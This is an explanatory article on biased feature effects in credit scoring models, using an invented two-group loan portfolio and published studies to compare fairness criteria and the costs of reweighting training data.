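# Correcting biased feature effects in credit models: reweighting, group recalibration and their costs

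## Biased feature effects and what a correction changes

A credit scoring model is a formula that estimates how likely a loan applicant is to fail to repay. Banks, card companies and online lenders use such models to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. To build one, a lender marks which past loans went bad and fits the formula so that its estimates come as close as possible to what happened. Lenders choose their own definition of a bad loan. Vilarino and Vicente (2020), in *An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring*, built a trial model on Brazilian data and counted a borrower as in default if a payment of more than 100 reais ran more than 90 days late within a year.

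A credit model's inputs, called features, include income, the age of the oldest account, the number of late payments and the share of the credit limit already in use. Its output is a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower will fail to repay. Logistic regression, the traditional method, gives each feature a fixed weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Newer methods combine hundreds of small decision trees and can treat a feature differently depending on the values of the others. The lender approves an application if its PD is no higher than a set cutoff. If the cutoff is 12%, for example, the lender rejects an applicant with a PD of 13%.

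Suppose a model predicts a PD of 8% for an applicant who missed a payment last year and 5% for an otherwise identical applicant who didn't. The feature effect of the missed payment is then 3 percentage points. A feature effect is how much the predicted PD changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Most of what follows is about whether such effects are the right size.

Discrimination law forbids lenders to hold certain characteristics, called protected attributes, against an applicant. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, sex, age and marital status, among others. The obvious way to comply is to train and use a model without the protected attribute, known as a blind model. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) explains that blind models are appealing because anyone with the documentation can check their inputs, whereas a loan officer who has met the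 applicant can hardly prove that race played no part in the decision.

The remaining features also differ between groups. A feature that stands in, wholly or partly, for a protected attribute is called a proxy. The textbook case is the postcode, which lenders once used to shut out Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. If one group defaults more often for reasons the lender cannot observe, and a feature is more common in that group, the fitting procedure will attribute some of the group's extra risk to the feature. The feature's effect is then biased, meaning that it is too large or too small because the feature partly stands in for group membership. This bias results from the fitting itself, even if no one intends it, as a small example shows.

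### One portfolio, seen without the group

An invented lender has 10,000 past loans, 8,000 to people in group A and 2,000 to people in group B. Group membership is the protected attribute. The lender has a single feature, Z, which is 1 if the borrower had recently taken out a short-term loan and 0 if not. The feature is realistic, since credit files have often left out short-term loans but Gillis notes that online lenders now use them. All the loans have ended, so the lender knows who defaulted.

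| Group | Z | Loans | Default rate | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6,400 | 6% | 384 |
| A | 1 | 1,600 | 10% | 160 |
| B | 0 | 800 | 14% | 112 |
| B | 1 | 1,200 | 18% | 216 |
| All | | 10,000 | 8.72% | 872 |

In group A, 10% of borrowers with a recent short-term loan default, compared with 6% of those without one. In group B, the rates are 18% and 14%. Once the borrower's group is known, a recent short-term loan therefore predicts 4 extra percentage points of default risk. Group B's default rate is 8 points higher than group A's with or without such a loan, and the lender cannot see why. Gillis gives wealth and access to credit as typical examples of factors that affect default, vary by race, and are missing from the lender's data.

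A blind model, which does not see the group, can distinguish these borrowers only by Z, so its best prediction for each value of Z is the average default rate of borrowers with that value. Of the 7,200 borrowers with Z=0, 496 defaulted (6.9%), and of the 2,800 with Z=1, 376 defaulted (13.4%). A recent short-term loan therefore appears to add 6.5 points to the default rate, although its effect within each group is 4 points.

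The extra 2.5 points come from the mix of people. Group B makes up 11.1% of the borrowers with Z=0 and 42.9% of those with Z=1. Moving from Z=0 to Z=1 therefore raises the chance that the borrower belongs to group B by 31.7 points, and belonging to group B goes with 8 points more risk:

apparent effect = 4 + 8 × (0.429 − 0.111) = 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 points

Econometricians call the second term omitted variable bias. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces this understanding of proxies through a series of papers going back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. If the groups had equal default rates at the same Z, or if short-term loans were equally common in both, the second term would be zero and a blind model would get the effect right. If group B were safer at a given Z, the term would be negative and the blind model would make Z look less risky than it is.

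With the cutoff at 12%, the blind model approves everyone with Z=0 and refuses everyone with Z=1. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. Whether this gap is unfair depends on the fairness measure used, and the measures conflict. Of the 2,800 people the model refuses, 2,424 would have repaid.

| Group | Z | Actual default rate | Blind model's PD | Error in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
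| A | 0 | 6% | 6.9% | +0.9 | approve |
| A | 1 | 10% | 13.4% | +3.4 | refuse |
| B | 0 | 14% | 6.9% | −7.1 | approve |
| B | 1 | 18% | 13.4% | −4.6 | refuse |

The inflated effect applies to a larger share of group B, where 60% of borrowers have Z=1, than of group A, where 20% do. But the 6.5 points are not simply a harm to group B, because the blind model's PDs for that group are too low in both rows of the table. The model most overstates the risk of the 1,600 people in group A who had taken a short-term loan, and they lose a loan they would have qualified for at their actual 10% default rate.

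This lender overstates the effect of Z and also has the wrong level of risk for each group. Correcting only the effect lowers the PD of people with short-term loans, who are disproportionately in group B. Correcting the level raises the PD of everyone in group B, whose actual default rates are above the cutoff with or without short-term loans. A lender who says it has "removed the bias" may have made either correction, and the two move approvals in opposite directions.

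The effect can also run the other way. Gillis gives an example in which ability determines who repays and is distributed equally across racial groups, but the lender can see only college attendance. Colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so not having attended college is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white borrower. The blind model therefore overstates minority borrowers' risk, and including race brings the groups' predicted risks closer together. Gillis concludes that nobody can tell in advance whether leaving the attribute out will narrow or widen the gap. This seems right, and it is a reason to calculate the effect for each portfolio instead of relying on a general rule.

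### How much of this happens in real data

One test is how well the remaining features predict the protected attribute. Researchers report the result as an AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Gillis used mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston to predict whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median, with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status, with an AUC of 0.9. Because the features were mostly conventional, Gillis treats these figures as a lower bound for lenders with richer data, such as phone bills, education, or the device an applicant uses to shop.

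Sex seems harder to recover. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) tried to predict it from 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card records and reached an AUC of at most 0.65, with better results when age and marital status were among the inputs. Among the purely financial features, the credit limit and the latest bill carried most of the signal. The paper concludes that blindness is a fundamentally flawed strategy, but its evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Its default models passed all the usual fairness checks, and a default model doesn't necessarily use the information about sex that its features contain. It will use that information only to the extent that sex helps to predict default once the other features are included, which is the "8 points" in the invented portfolio.

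Vilarino and Vicente measured one feature's effect more directly. Their model had ten features and no information on race, but one feature was the first three digits of the applicant's postcode. They used SHAP, which splits each prediction into contributions from each feature, and averaged the postcode's contribution for each area. Those averages had a correlation of 83% with the share of residents who did not describe themselves as white in the census. They then took applicants from the state of São Paulo, where that share is 36%, and gave them postcodes from Bahia, where it is 78%, changing nothing else. The credit score fell in 99.8% of cases. When they replaced the postcode with the area's racial composition, they got a virtually identical model.

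Vilarino and Vicente had no data on the race of individual borrowers, so they could not measure how much of the postcode's effect would remain within a single racial group. Some of it might remain, because a weak local job market raises the risk of default for everyone who lives there, and in Brazil the strength of an area's job market is correlated with its racial composition. Their estimate corresponds to the 6.5 in the invented portfolio, and they had no way to estimate the 4.

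The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) tested whether credit features stand in for race. Federal Reserve staff built a scoring model from 312 credit-bureau features and linked the records of 232,467 people to their race and age. They then re-estimated the weights in ways that kept race from influencing them. One version fitted the model to non-Hispanic white borrowers only. Another used everyone but gave each racial group its own baseline during fitting, then ignored the baselines when computing scores. If features had been standing in for race, the weights would have changed and Black borrowers' scores would have risen.

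Black borrowers' average scores rose by 0.1 point on a scale of 0 to 100. The gap in average score between Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers was 28.3 points, so biased weights accounted for almost none of it. The staff looked closely at accounts with finance companies because critics had called these a likely proxy for race. That feature closely resembles Z. Its weights were nearly the same in all three models, and predictions got worse without it.

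The staff did find a small biased effect for age. The ordinary model gave too little weight to the average age of a person's accounts. When the staff controlled for the borrower's own age, the weights on that feature spread further apart, and the average score rose by 1.5 points for people aged 62 or over and fell by 0.4 points for people under 30.

The invented portfolio is so much worse mainly because Z is spread so unevenly between the groups. Its correlation with group membership is 0.36, while no feature in the Federal Reserve's model had a correlation with race above 0.1. The example is deliberately exaggerated to make the corrections visible. It is hard to say how much it exaggerates for a lender today, because the Federal Reserve's study is nearly twenty years old and covers only credit-bureau records, and the data that online lenders have added since is the kind most likely to track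 race or age.

Model flexibility may also matter. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, tested a range of models on a set of retail borrowers. With gender left out, most models passed their statistical tests of fairness, but some highly non-linear ones failed, and the outcome shifted a good deal with the technical settings that the modeller chooses before training. A plausible reason for the failures is that a flexible model can combine several features, each only weakly related to gender, into a close proxy for it. Checking the inputs one at a time would miss that.

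### What counts as a proxy

One remedy is to delete features that partly stand in for the group, but people disagree about which features those are. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) collects several definitions in use in lending. On a narrow one, from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, a feature discriminates by proxy when it predicts the outcome *because* it is correlated with the protected attribute. On another, a feature is objectionable if it still correlates with race after everything that reflects fundamental credit risk is removed from it. A model bill that Gillis discusses is much broader and would bar credit scores from giving significance to any data highly correlated with characteristics such as race or sex.

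To apply the narrower definitions, lenders would need a reliable account of what causes default, which they do not have. Gillis points out that even postcodes probably carry some real information about risk. The invented feature Z is similarly mixed, with 4 points of its effect holding inside each group and 2.5 coming from the group mix. Deleting Z would remove both parts, and because this lender has no other features, it would give all 10,000 borrowers the same PD of 8.7%. A real lender has other features, and some of them would pick up part of the deleted feature's effect, including the proxy part.

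### Where a correction can act

A lender that wants to keep Z and still deal with the bias can intervene at four points. It can reweight past loans in the training data so that group and default are no longer linked. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) simulates this with six kinds of model. The lender can also change the feature's effect. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed fitting the model with the protected attribute included, so that the group's extra risk is not attributed to Z, and then leaving the attribute out when predicting. The lender can instead keep the model and change the score, by fitting a separate conversion from score to PD for each group, or accept the PDs and move the cutoff. Hurlin and colleagues sort corrections by whether they come before, during or after training. Their own proposal gives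 every applicant the same value for one troublesome feature in a finished model, which makes it a change to a feature's effect.

Where the correction is made also matters legally. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, while disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. A model that doesn't use the protected attribute guards against a charge of disparate treatment but can still produce a disparate impact. The tools for reducing that impact all require knowing or estimating which group each person belongs to.

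Much recent work therefore tries to use group data only during model development. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (2024) trains the model with the protected attribute, then assigns every applicant the same value for that attribute at prediction time. The method in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) uses group data only offline, to test whether features act as proxies for group membership and to train a separate adjuster. The lending model never receives the group data.

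## Measuring the disparity and choosing what to equalise

Before a lender reweights its data or moves a cutoff, it has to measure the gap between the groups and decide whether that gap is an error. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, mention a catalogue of 21 fairness criteria and note that most of them derive from three. All three are easy to compute, but they give different answers about which group the blind model treats badly.

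### Three measurements of one model

Calibration within groups holds if, among people given the same PD, each group defaults at that rate. A PD of 10% then means a 10% risk whoever the applicant is. For every value s of the PD:

P(default | PD = s, group A) = P(default | PD = s, group B) = s

Approval parity, which computer scientists call independence or demographic parity, holds if the lender approves the same share of each group:

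P(PD ≤ cutoff | group A) = P(PD ≤ cutoff | group B)

Error-rate parity, or separation, compares people who turned out alike. It holds if the lender wrongly refuses good borrowers at the same rate in each group and wrongly approves bad borrowers at the same rate in each group:

P(PD > cutoff | repays, group A) = P(PD > cutoff | repays, group B)

P(PD ≤ cutoff | defaults, group A) = P(PD ≤ cutoff | defaults, group B)

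The invented lender's blind model assigns two PDs, 6.9% and 13.4%, and refuses everyone with Z=1. It refuses 1,440 of the 7,456 people in group A who repaid, and 984 of the 1,672 in group B. The other figures come from similar counts.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate at a PD of 6.9% | 6% | 14% |
| Default rate at a PD of 13.4% | 10% | 18% |
| Share approved | 80% | 40% |
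| Good borrowers refused | 19.3% | 58.9% |
| Bad borrowers approved | 70.6% | 34.1% |

The blind model fails every test. Its calibration error on the 10,000 loans favours group B, because people in that group default 8 percentage points more often than people in group A with the same PD. But on the same loans it also refuses good borrowers from group B three times as often as those from group A, so its error rates disadvantage group B.

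One version of the error-rate test needs no cutoff. It compares the average PD of good borrowers in each group, and does the same for bad borrowers. A score has balance if the groups' averages are equal in both comparisons. Here good borrowers have an average PD of 8.2% in group A and 10.7% in group B, so group B does worse on this test too.

### Why the three cannot hold together

Overall, 6.8% of group A and 16.4% of group B default. That difference is enough to make the criteria incompatible.

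Suppose a score had both calibration and balance. Write u for the average PD of people who repay and v for the average PD of people who default. Balance means that u and v are the same in both groups. Calibration means that a group's average PD equals its default rate, p. But a group's average PD is also a weighted average of u and v:

p = (1 − p) × u + p × v

Rearranged, this gives:

p ÷ (1 − p) = u ÷ (1 − v)

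The left side is 0.073 for group A and 0.196 for group B. The right side must be the same for both groups, because u and v do not vary by group. No score can satisfy both equations unless the default rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, with a PD of 0 for everyone who repays and 1 for everyone who defaults. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, credit this result to a 2016 paper by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan.

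A similar calculation works for decisions. The odds of default are the chance of defaulting divided by the chance of repaying. Among the people a lender approves:

default odds among the approved = default odds in the group × (share of bad borrowers approved ÷ share of good borrowers approved)

Among approved borrowers, the default odds in group A are 0.073 × (0.706 ÷ 0.807) = 0.064, which corresponds to a 6% default rate. In group B they are 0.196 × (0.341 ÷ 0.411) = 0.163, or a 14% default rate. Error-rate parity would make the ratio in brackets the same for both groups. The default odds among approved borrowers would then be 2.7 times as high in group B as in group A, unless the lender approved no bad borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues cite the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) for the general point that the criteria conflict.

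Approval parity also conflicts with the other measures. If the lender approves the same share of good borrowers in both groups and the same share of bad ones, group A will have a higher approval rate because it has a larger share of good borrowers. The approval rates could match only if the lender approved good and bad borrowers equally often, in which case its model would be useless. Calibration gives the groups different average PDs, so a common cutoff will approve equal shares only by coincidence. A lender can equalise approval rates by using a different cutoff for each group, but the other measures will then show a gap.

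### Linked records from the United States

Few researchers can run these tests on real borrowers, because credit files do not record race. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in the latest draft of the same paper, linked credit-bureau files to census forms and tax returns for over 25 million people, which gave them self-reported race. They study VantageScore 4.0, a common commercial score from 300 to 850 that predicts whether a person will fall 90 or more days behind on any account. The score cannot use race, income, address or age.

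To test calibration, Bakker and colleagues took people's credit scores in 2016 and looked at who fell 90 days behind over the next four years. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell that far behind, compared with 52% of Hispanic, 47% of white and 39% of Asian borrowers. At the same score, 54% of people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of the income distribution fell behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the top fifth. The racial gap is widest among young adults, whose credit files are short. Black 25-year-olds were 23% more likely to fall behind than white 25-year-olds with the same score. The gap narrows by the age of 30 but never closes. Bakker and colleagues also built their own predictions from the credit files and saw broadly similar patterns, so the gap isn't specific to one company's formula.

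VantageScore's own test, published in 2022, had found no such gap. The company did not have each person's race, so it used the racial make-up of ZIP codes instead. When Bakker and colleagues repeated the test that way, the gap largely disappeared, and they conclude that the ZIP-code method is the main reason the two results differ. The invented portfolio shows how this can happen. Suppose that, among people with the same Z, group B makes up 60% of those in one set of postcodes and 10% of those in all the others. The lender would see a default gap of 8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 4 points between the two sets, half the true gap. A lender that guesses group membership from addresses should therefore expect to understate its calibration error.

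The paper's *Online Appendix* contains the test of balance. Among people born between 1978 and 1985 who had no 90-day delinquency from 2016 to 2020, white borrowers' scores averaged 735 at the start of the period and Black borrowers' averaged 75 points lower. Among those who did have one, the gap was 39 points. In the 2025 draft, among people with no late payments at all between 1997 and 2020, Black borrowers had an average score of 773 at age 35 and white borrowers 788. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference must come from other things in the file, such as how much of their credit limits people use or how old their accounts are.

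At the same score, Black borrowers fall behind more often than white borrowers, and among people who keep up their payments, Black borrowers have lower scores. Correcting these two disparities would require moving scores in opposite directions. To restore calibration, a scoring company would have to lower Black borrowers' scores relative to white borrowers' scores. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the predictive information in race would widen the score gap between the two groups from 100 points to about 130. To restore balance, the company would have to narrow that gap.

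The invented lender faces the same choice. Replacing its PDs with the true default rates (6%, 10%, 14% and 18%) would calibrate them perfectly, but the average PD of good borrowers would rise from 10.7% to 16.4% in group B and fall from 8.2% to 6.8% in group A. The gap in balance would grow from 2.6 points to 9.6. To narrow the gap in error rates instead, the lender would have to approve more people in group B with Z=1, who default at 18% and whose PD is already 4.6 points too low.

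Bakker and colleagues conclude that changing the scoring system is a difficult way to close gaps in access to credit, because the scores already understate the differences in repayment. That follows if calibration is the goal, but it is less persuasive to someone who cares mainly about the people who would have repaid, so the choice of emphasis matters. The 2025 abstract presented the calibration and balance results as opposing findings, while the 2026 draft concentrates on calibration and leaves balance to the appendix.

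### A wrong level or missing information

A group's PDs can all be too high or too low, which is an error of level. They can also be right on average but fail to separate good borrowers from bad, because the lender lacks the information to tell them apart. A correction can fix the level but can't supply the missing information.

The invented portfolio has both problems. The level is wrong by 8 points, which the lender can see by comparing default rates at each PD. The missing information shows up in the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good borrower ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.55 within group A and 0.54 within group B, barely better than chance. Replacing the PDs with the true default rates removes the 8-point error but leaves both AUCs unchanged, because people in the same group keep the same order. Of the 1,200 people in group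 B with Z=1, 984 will repay, and nothing in this lender's data distinguishes them from the 216 who won't.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, examined how much of the problem comes from missing information among American mortgage applicants. They used credit files for 50 million people from the bureau TransUnion between 2009 and 2017, inferred minority status from names and addresses, and counted applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income as low-income. Nobody can observe how a refused applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they looked at whether applicants fell 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit lines within two years.

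The commercial score (VantageScore 3.0) predicted these outcomes less well for both groups, with an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes. To find out why, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants with up to 219 credit-file features, using logistic regression and two methods that combine many decision trees. They trained a separate model for each group, which should have helped if the problem was forcing one formula on everyone. They also gave both groups equal weight, which should have helped if the problem was too few minority borrowers in the data. (This differs from the reweighting that breaks the link between group and default.) Neither change made any real difference to the accuracy gap with any of the three methods. The separate models had little to gain because they used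 similar features in similar ways.

The groups' credit files differed. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Predictions were also weaker for files that already contained a severe default, which were again about twice as common among minority applicants. In Blattner and Nelson's rough decomposition, such differences in the files account for 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap. The rest is concentrated among people with no past default. Adding payday-loan records from another bureau, which might have supplied missing information, did not narrow the gap.

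Their result suggests a way to diagnose a model:

1. Sort past loans by PD and compare the default rates of the groups at each level. If one group's rates are higher or lower throughout, the level is wrong, and a correction can fix it.
2. Compute the AUC separately within each group. Adjusting the level will not change it.
3. If the AUC is low in one group, fit a model to that group alone. An improvement means that the shared model was using that group's data badly. If nothing improves, the information is probably missing from the data.

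A low AUC alone does not prove that the data are poor, because people who are all about equally risky are hard to rank with any data. Blattner and Nelson therefore built a statistical model of mortgage lending that allows the spread of true risk to differ between groups. They still estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores, measured as a standard deviation, was 2.2 times that in other applicants' scores.

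Noise in the data can also look like a score set at the wrong level for a group. Truly safe borrowers are scarcer in a high-risk group, so a good score there is more often a fluke. Among people with the same good score, those from the high-risk group are therefore worse risks on average than those from a low-risk group. Simulations by Blattner and Nelson produce a calibration gap of this kind even when the score is neither too high nor too low on average. The gap between the 61% and 47% that Bakker and colleagues found could likewise arise from thin files combined with different default rates, so it does not show that anyone gave a feature the wrong weight. A lender could still remove the gap by recalibrating for each group, but the noisier the data, the more the corrected PDs would bunch around the group's average. Good borrowers in a high-risk group would then look riskier than they are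 because the lender has too little information about them.

Better information would help them more. In their lending model, Blattner and Nelson found that making scores equally precise for all applicants would cut the gaps in approval rates and in misdirected lending by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom it was already profitable to approve. One way to get that information, Blattner suggests, according to an article from Stanford's business school, is to lend to some people with low scores and see who repays.

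Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model and found that the model predicted default better for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better. The model also ranked those borrowers higher than the score did. The disagreement with Blattner and Nelson is smaller than it looks, since a better model can raise accuracy for a disadvantaged group without a separate model for that group. But Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models only matched the commercial score, so the studies do differ on how much more information a model can extract from a thin file. A lender can test this on its own portfolio by trying a better model before it decides that its data are what limits accuracy.

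### Which gap to call an error

The argument for calibration is that borrowers given a particular PD should default at that rate, whichever group they belong to. If they don't, the lender will set the wrong price, hold too little money against losses, or approve people in one group who are riskier than those it refuses in another. Calibration also relies only on what the lender can know when it makes the decision.

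This is a weak guarantee, though. Suppose the invented lender ignored Z and gave everyone in group A a PD of 6.8% and everyone in group B a PD of 16.4%. Both groups would default at exactly the predicted rates, so the model would pass, but the lender would refuse everyone in group B solely because of their group. Kozodoi and colleagues object that such a criterion can hold while the lender refuses good borrowers far more often in one group than in the other. They add that ordinary training tends to satisfy it without intervention, so adopting it as the standard amounts to accepting the present distribution of loans as fair.

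Another weakness is that calibration takes the record of defaults as given. If low scores lead to expensive loans, and expensive loans lead to missed payments, a calibrated score would partly be predicting its own effects. Bakker and colleagues leave that effect for future research. But they think unequal loan terms explain little of the early gap, because most young adults' delinquencies are on bills such as phone and utilities, which have standard terms.

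A lender can check approval parity without knowing who would have repaid, so the check covers every applicant, including those the lender rejected. Approval parity also appeals to anyone who thinks past discrimination has distorted the repayment record. The usual objection, which Kozodoi and colleagues share, is that a loan does not always benefit the borrower. If a group has more people who cannot repay, equal approval rates will leave more of its members in default, with debts and a damaged credit file. Kozodoi and colleagues think this could widen the financial gap the policy was meant to close.

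Kozodoi and colleagues prefer error-rate parity for that reason. A refused applicant who would have repaid loses an opportunity, and an approved applicant who defaults also ends up worse off, often by more than the refused applicant. Error-rate parity counts both kinds of mistake and still lets approval rates differ where repayment differs. It also penalises a model that works well only for the majority. This matters to borrowers because, in Bakker and colleagues' figures, people who never fell behind still had lower scores if they belonged to a disadvantaged group.

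The main reply is that unequal error rates do not show that a model's PDs are wrong. If the invented lender uses the true default rates as PDs, a cutoff of 12% still refuses every good borrower in group B and none in group A, because of where the groups' risks lie relative to the cutoff. This is a real hardship for the good borrowers in group B, but equalising the error rates would require the lender to treat people with the same risk differently. The lender also cannot identify the good borrowers when it decides, because they become good borrowers only by repaying.

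Error rates also depend on the cutoff. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, point out that such measures assess a model together with a decision rule, so a model can look more or less fair when only the rule changes. If the invented lender raised its cutoff from 12% to 14%, it would approve everyone, so approval parity and error-rate parity would both hold even though its PDs would be no more accurate than before.

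The formula that Kozodoi and colleagues use for error-rate parity adds the gap in bad borrowers approved to the gap in good borrowers refused, with signs chosen so that the gaps reinforce each other when the lender is stricter with one group. The blind model scores 0.38 on this measure, where 0 is perfect. If one group suffers more of both errors, as noisier data would tend to cause, the gaps offset each other and the score can be close to zero. A lender should therefore report the two error rates separately.

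I'd not expect argument alone to settle the choice.

Kozodoi and colleagues want a wider public debate about the criteria and more study of their long-term effects. For the narrower task of correcting a biased model, calibration is the better test of whether the PDs are wrong, because it is the only one of the three criteria that compares them with actual outcomes. Error rates are more useful for showing who is harmed by the lender's lack of information, and so where better data would help most.

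## Reweighting the training data

Reweighting leaves the fitting procedure alone and changes how much each past loan counts in it. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, proposed it for data in which the outcome depends on some attribute without justification, for instance because a biased decision process produced the records. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out the procedure in full. Each loan gets a weight that depends only on the borrower's group and on whether the loan defaulted:

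weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of loans that would fall in that cell if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually does. Dividing both by P(group) simplifies the fraction to the overall rate of the outcome divided by its rate within the group. A defaulted loan in group B gets a weight of 8.72% ÷ 16.4% = 0.532, so it counts as about half a loan.

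| Group and outcome | Loans | Loans if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 7,456 | 7,302 | 0.979 |
| A, defaulted | 544 | 698 | 1.282 |
| B, repaid | 1,672 | 1,826 | 1.092 |
| B, defaulted | 328 | 174 | 0.532 |

In the weighted data, both groups default at 8.72%. The invented lender refits its blind model, which still uses only Z. The 7,200 loans with Z=0 carry a weight of 7,195, including 552 from defaults, so their PD is 7.7%. The 2,800 loans with Z=1 carry a weight of 2,805, including 320 from defaults, so their PD is 11.4%. The effect of a recent short-term loan falls from 6.5 points to 3.7, close to the 4-point effect within each group.

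The lender needs group labels to compute the weights but not to score an applicant. Kamiran and Calders intended this, partly because a model that uses the group to predict may discriminate in the opposite direction. In this portfolio, a group-aware model fitted to the weighted loans would do so, giving PDs of 7.7% and 12.7% to group A and 7.3% and 9.7% to group B. With the cutoff at 12%, the lender would refuse group A applicants who default at 10% and approve group B applicants who default at 18%.

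The group labels in the training data also have to be right. If the lender guesses group membership and a quarter of the people it labels B really belong to A, the people labeled B would have a default rate of 14% instead of 16.4%. The weight on defaulters labeled B would then be 0.62 instead of 0.53, and the correction would be weaker.

### Why the effect lands near 4

The weights multiply the odds of default by a constant in each group, 1.31 in group A and 0.49 in group B. *Reweighting is not Harmless* gives the equivalent rule for a logistic regression that includes the group: each group's log-odds shift by the overall log-odds of the event minus the group's own. Within each group, Z still multiplies the odds by the same factor, but its effect in percentage points changes because the starting default rate has changed. In the weighted data, Z adds 5.0 points in group A and 2.3 in group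 B, and the blind model's 3.7 points is a blend of the two.

The match with 4 is partly luck, because the weighting formula doesn't use Z. The weights equalise the groups' overall default rates, but the bias in Z's effect came from group B's extra risk *at the same Z*. After weighting, group B looks slightly safer than group A among people with Z=0 (7.3% against 7.7%) and clearly safer among people with Z=1 (9.7% against 12.7%). The proxy part of Z's effect has fallen from 2.5 points to slightly below zero.

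If group B instead defaulted at the same rates as group A for each value of Z, 6% and 10%, the blind model's 4-point effect would already be correct. Group B would still default more often overall, 8.4% against 6.8%, because a larger share of its members have short-term loans. Reweighting would remove that difference too, reducing the effect of Z to 3.5 points. Because reweighting shrinks correct effects as well as inflated ones, a lender should first find out whether a feature effect is biased, as the Federal Reserve's staff did.

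Whether reweighting is the right repair depends on the type of distortion in the data. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) assumes a fair world that the analyst sees only through distorted records, and compares two distortions. In selection bias, a person's chance of appearing in the records depends on group and outcome. The paper proves that this multiplies each group's odds by a constant, which reweighting can reverse. In label bias, some recorded outcomes are wrong. This changes the probabilities linearly, which a constant multiplier on the odds will not generally undo.

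Reweighting would recover the truth about the invented borrowers only if the groups were equally risky in reality and the file over-represented group B's defaulters, relative to its good borrowers, by a factor of 2.7 compared with group A. These are strong assumptions. If a lender had been stricter with group B in the past, its file would more likely under-represent that group's defaulters, because it would have screened out more of the group's bad risks.

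### The output is no longer a default probability

| Group | Z | Actual default rate | Blind model's PD | After reweighting | Error in points after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6% | 6.9% | 7.7% | +1.7 |
| A | 1 | 10% | 13.4% | 11.4% | +1.4 |
| B | 0 | 14% | 6.9% | 7.7% | −6.3 |
| B | 1 | 18% | 13.4% | 11.4% | −6.6 |

Group B defaults at 16.4%, but the blind model gives it an average PD of 10.8%. Reweighting makes this error larger by lowering the average to 9.9%. It also introduces an error for everyone with Z=1 taken together, who default at 13.4%. The blind model's average PD for them was correct, but the reweighted model's is 11.4%.

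With the cutoff still at 12%, the lender now approves all 10,000 applicants. Approval rates are equal, but only because the score for Z=1 is now below 12%, while those borrowers actually default at a rate above 12%. If the lender notices this and lowers the cutoff to 10%, it again refuses everyone with Z=1, which restores its original decisions and the same gaps in approvals and error rates. With one feature, reweighting can change the scores but not the order of the applicants.

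With more features the order does change, though equal default rates in the weighted data still don't guarantee equal decisions. MathWorks' *Bias Mitigation in Credit Scoring by Reweighting*, a worked example for the company's statistics software, fits a scorecard without age and then weights the training data so that default rates are equal across age groups. Among the test customers, the original scorecard classed people under 30 as bad risks 54 percentage points more often than people aged 45 to 59. Reweighting reduced that gap to 39 percentage points. The penalty for an income below 30,000 shrank from 0.62 to 0.38 scorecard points, and the AUC fell from 0.669 to 0.639.

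Reweighting does not guarantee equal error rates either. *FairBalance* (2021) shows that the weights meet a necessary condition for them, but that the sufficient condition also requires the two outcomes to be equally common, which is almost never true of default and repayment.

Kozodoi and colleagues measured the trade-offs of reweighting on seven real credit datasets, comparing borrowers under 25 with older ones. On average, it cut the gap in approval rates by 66% and their measure of the gap in error rates by 61%. But it widened the gap in the share of approved borrowers who repaid, their measure of calibration, by 38%. AUC fell by 3%, and profit also fell.

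A lender can accept a miscalibrated score if it uses the score only to rank applicants, but it needs accurate probabilities to price loans. If the lender loses half of every loan that defaults, the reweighted PD implies losses of 5.7% of the money lent to borrowers with Z=1, while the real figure is 6.7%. An interest rate that just covered the predicted losses would therefore be one percentage point too low.

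Errors in loss provisions, the money set aside for expected defaults, are less visible. On the original portfolio they cancel out, because the model predicts 130 too few defaults in group B (198 instead of 328) and 130 too many in group A (674 instead of 544). If group B grew to half of the lending, the model would predict 917 defaults per 10,000 loans, but 1,160 would occur. The ordinary blind model would also predict too few, at 951.

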